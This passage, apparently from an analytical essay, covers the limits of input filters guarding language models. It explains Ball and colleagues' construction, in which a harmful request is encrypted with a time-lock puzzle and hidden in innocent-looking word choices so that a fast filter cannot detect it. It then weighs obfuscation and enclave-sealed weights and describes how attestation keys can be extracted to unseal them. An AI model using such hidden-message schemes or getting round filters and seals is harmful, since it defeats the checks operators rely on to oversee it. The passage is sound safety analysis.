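In a small example, $n=5\times11=55$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 55: 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16. The last remainder, 16, is the solution. The maker knows the two primes and can use a shortcut, because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat whenever the exponent grows by $(5-1)(11-1)=40$. The exponent $2^{10}=1{,}024$ can therefore be reduced to 24, and $2^{24}$ also leaves 16. The shortcut saves no work here, but with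 large primes and a billion squarings, the maker needs only a few thousand steps, while the solver has to do all the squarings one after another.

Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle. The result looks random, so they can hide it in the random word choices that produce an innocent-looking text. A model built for the purpose recovers the hidden message, solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the text from a harmless prompt.

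Informally, the main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. This holds if nobody can speed up the repeated squaring without knowing the primes, and it holds even if the filter's builders can experiment with the model during training.

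In the formal version, the model needs roughly $t$ steps, and the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take well under a million. It therefore does not directly apply to a service like the one in the STACK experiment, whose main filter was more than half the size of its model.

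It also doesn't show how often typical filters fail. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, and ordinary chatbots aren't built to solve puzzles hidden in their users' choice of words. But they argue that flaws that look artificial in theory have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016. A milder version of the problem is already familiar, since a capable model may decode a message that a small guard model cannot.

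I think the theorem is best read as ruling out a general recipe for making any untrusted model safe with a filter that takes little compute. The paper's broader conclusion, that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, goes further than that. An operator who wants to know whether a particular filter works with a particular model still has to test them together.

Erase-and-check is consistent with the theorem because its guarantee covers only requests that the filter recognises when they appear alone. The hidden request in Ball and colleagues' construction never appears in readable form, so erasing parts of the prompt would not reveal it.

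Two more theorems cover filters that are at least as powerful as the model, but they apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the model has a secret key and the attacker encrypts requests with the matching public key.

Another theorem describes a case in which a filter on the model's answers cannot distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. The harm in this case becomes apparent only when someone acts on the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The theorem is less relevant to answers that a competent reader can recognise as dangerous, such as a recipe for a nerve agent.

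### Do the assumptions still hold?

All these theorems depend on some problem being hard to solve, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted one of the best-known assumptions of this kind. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions on $n$ yes-or-no variables can all be true together. According to the hypothesis, the time needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic as

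$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})} .$$

This is just enough to refute the hypothesis. For a million variables, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 967,000, if we ignore the constant hidden in the $O$ and use logarithms to base 2. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) describes the algorithms as unlikely to be practical. Brunner and colleagues consider an older, weaker hypothesis still plausible. It rules out running times of $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$.

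Ball and colleagues did not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their main theorem assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut, and the others assume encryption that no polynomial-time program can break. Cryptographers have known for decades how to factor large numbers in less than exponential time, and they compensate by using larger numbers. Turning a factoring problem into 3SAT and running the new algorithms on it would be slower than using those methods. The refutation of the hypothesis therefore gives no apparent reason to doubt the theorems.

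A US government warning in December could matter more. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The published guidance does not say that any algorithm has been broken. It suggests 3,072-bit RSA, whose security relies on the difficulty of factoring, as a stopgap for systems that can't be upgraded yet.

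Outside experts have tried to guess what the companies found. In comments collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers that some widely used elliptic curves, another basis for encryption, are broken or much weaker than people thought, but that RSA might hold for now. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and was briefed on the discovery, advises organisations to include RSA in their plans for urgent replacement.

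If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, a filter could use the same shortcut as the puzzle's maker, and the current proof of the main theorem would fail. Researchers have built other time-lock puzzles from lattices, a different kind of mathematical structure, but Ball and colleagues have not extended their theorem to those puzzles. A few days before the warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack that it said lowers long-term confidence in structured lattices but does not affect today's systems.

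Losing the proof would not make filters any better. It would only leave open whether a fast filter could work for every model.

### Programs that run but cannot be understood

One of Ball and colleagues' constructions needs a model with a secret key, but a published model would contain that key in its weights, where others could look for it. A developer who bundles a filter with a model has a similar problem, because anyone with the program can find and remove the filter. Program obfuscation would in principle solve both problems by scrambling a program so that it produces the same outputs but its code reveals nothing beyond them. A user could query an ideally obfuscated model but could not retrain it or separate it from its filter.

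In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can achieve this ideal for every program. Their proof starts with two programs. The first prints a secret password when given one particular long number and otherwise prints 0. The second takes another program, runs it on the same long number, and reveals the secret if the correct password comes out. Someone who has the code of both can feed the first program to the second and get the secret at once, however well the code is scrambled, while someone who can only send inputs to them would have to guess the number. Barak and colleagues then combined the two into a single program.

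Their result means that a developer can't rely on a general obfuscation method with the ideal guarantee, though it doesn't prove that a language model with a filter is one of the programs that nobody can obfuscate.

Cryptographers therefore turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and always give the same answers, such as one that computes $x^2-1$ and one that computes $(x-1)(x+1)$, nobody can efficiently tell which one they have after obfuscation. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build this from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. One of these assumptions concerns elliptic curves, so the December warning may matter here too.

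This weaker form hides at least as much as any other program of the same size that gives the same answers. It would protect a bundled filter if there were such a program in which nobody could separate the filter from the model. Nobody has shown that one exists for a language model, so the guarantee may not protect the filter.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Early experimental implementations of obfuscation took hours to handle programs that only compared a short input with a stored value. A language model with 14 billion weights performs about 14 billion multiplications for each token, and each multiplication takes hundreds of elementary logic operations. Obfuscation would have to hide trillions of these operations per token, and hiding each one would add a lot of computation.

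Even if the filter were perfectly obfuscated, a user could still fool it. They could query it in private without limit, which would make an attack that needs hundreds of thousands of queries, like UK AISI's, much easier to run.

### Weights that only a sealed chip can read

Hardware offers a more practical way to hide a program from its user. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the operating system cannot read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA as examples. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so someone who copies it from outside gets only scrambled data.

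A developer could use an enclave to release a model that runs only with its filter. The developer would publish the encrypted weights along with a software package containing the filter. When a user starts the package in an enclave, the processor computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads. These hashes, called measurements, change if anyone alters the software. The processor then signs a report of the measurements with a secret key that its manufacturer built into the chip. This process, called remote attestation, lets the developer check what the user's machine is running.

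The developer's server would compare the measurements with the expected values and send the decryption key only if they all matched. If the user had removed the filter, the measurements would differ and the weights would stay encrypted. To stop anyone from reusing an old report, the server would include a fresh random number in its request, and the processor would have to sign that number too.

The guarantee also depends on the software around the filter. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) lists the firmware, the core of the operating system and several other layers among the software that a user of an enclave has to trust. If any of them could copy the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk, sealing would not protect the weights, even if every measurement were correct. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is benign. For a sealed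 model, the attestation report would prove that the filter is switched on, but not that it catches harmful requests.

Existing proposals use enclaves for a closely related task, evaluating confidential models. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a developer and an auditor run safety benchmarks on a model inside an enclave, so the auditor can trust the results without seeing the weights. Only the weights need to stay confidential, and the software that runs the model can be public. *Double Blind Evals* aims to protect both the model and the test questions, and each side checks the enclave's measurements before it releases anything.

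These designs support the claim that software can use weights without revealing them to the other party. Audits and benchmark runs don't test whether the weights would stay hidden for years on an attacker's machine.

The same technique could help check compliance with the licence conditions on open image models. When Black Forest Labs checks whether a business runs the required filter, an attestation would be better evidence than the business's word. This would only require a business that wants to prove it is following the rules, not encrypted weights or the cooperation of criminals.

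### When the attacker owns the machine

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves in commercial use. *Crossroads* (2026) cites attacks that leaked confidential data and others that let attackers forge attestations. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack recovered attestation keys from Intel's older SGX enclaves. In 2025 TEE.fail extracted secrets, in some cases including attestation keys, from newer Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one, and the developer's server would send it the means to decrypt the weights.

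The TEE.fail attack required physical access to the machine, and chip makers generally don't promise that their enclaves will withstand physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud company with guarded buildings, where enclaves mainly protect customers' data from other software and from the company's staff. But a sealed open release gives the chip to the person it is meant to restrain. The chip's key is a proper secret in Kerckhoffs's sense, but the attacker can try to extract it at home.

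One person who extracts a sealed model's weights can publish them unencrypted for everyone. If 10,000 people install the model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of extracting the weights, the chance that nobody succeeds is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. After a leak, the chip maker can revoke the stolen key and repair the flaw to protect future models, but nobody can seal the published weights again.

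A seal could still be worthwhile if it delayed the first leak by a year, far longer than Z.ai's two weeks. However, a developer who wants only a delay could more simply keep the weights private for a year and offer the model as a hosted service.

### Are sealed weights still open?

Anyone could download a model with sealed weights, but only people with a suitable processor and the developer's approval could run it, and nobody could modify it without permission. The weights would therefore not be open in the ordinary sense. In terms of control, the model would be another case of on-device enforcement, like Apple's Communication Safety.

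Some benefits of local use would remain. A clinic could still keep patient notes on its own machine, if it trusted the sealed software not to pass them on. It could retrain the model on its own records only if the developer allowed this inside the enclave. Researchers would lose access to gradients and internal activity, which Qi and colleagues needed to find out why TAR's safeguards failed. If the seal worked, such flaws would be harder for attackers to exploit and for anyone outside the company to discover.

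The developer could also cut off access, which it cannot do with an ordinary open release. If its server stopped sending decryption keys, because of a new law, a bankruptcy or a dispute with a customer, the model would no longer start. An operator who chose open weights to avoid suddenly losing access would still face that risk with a sealed model.
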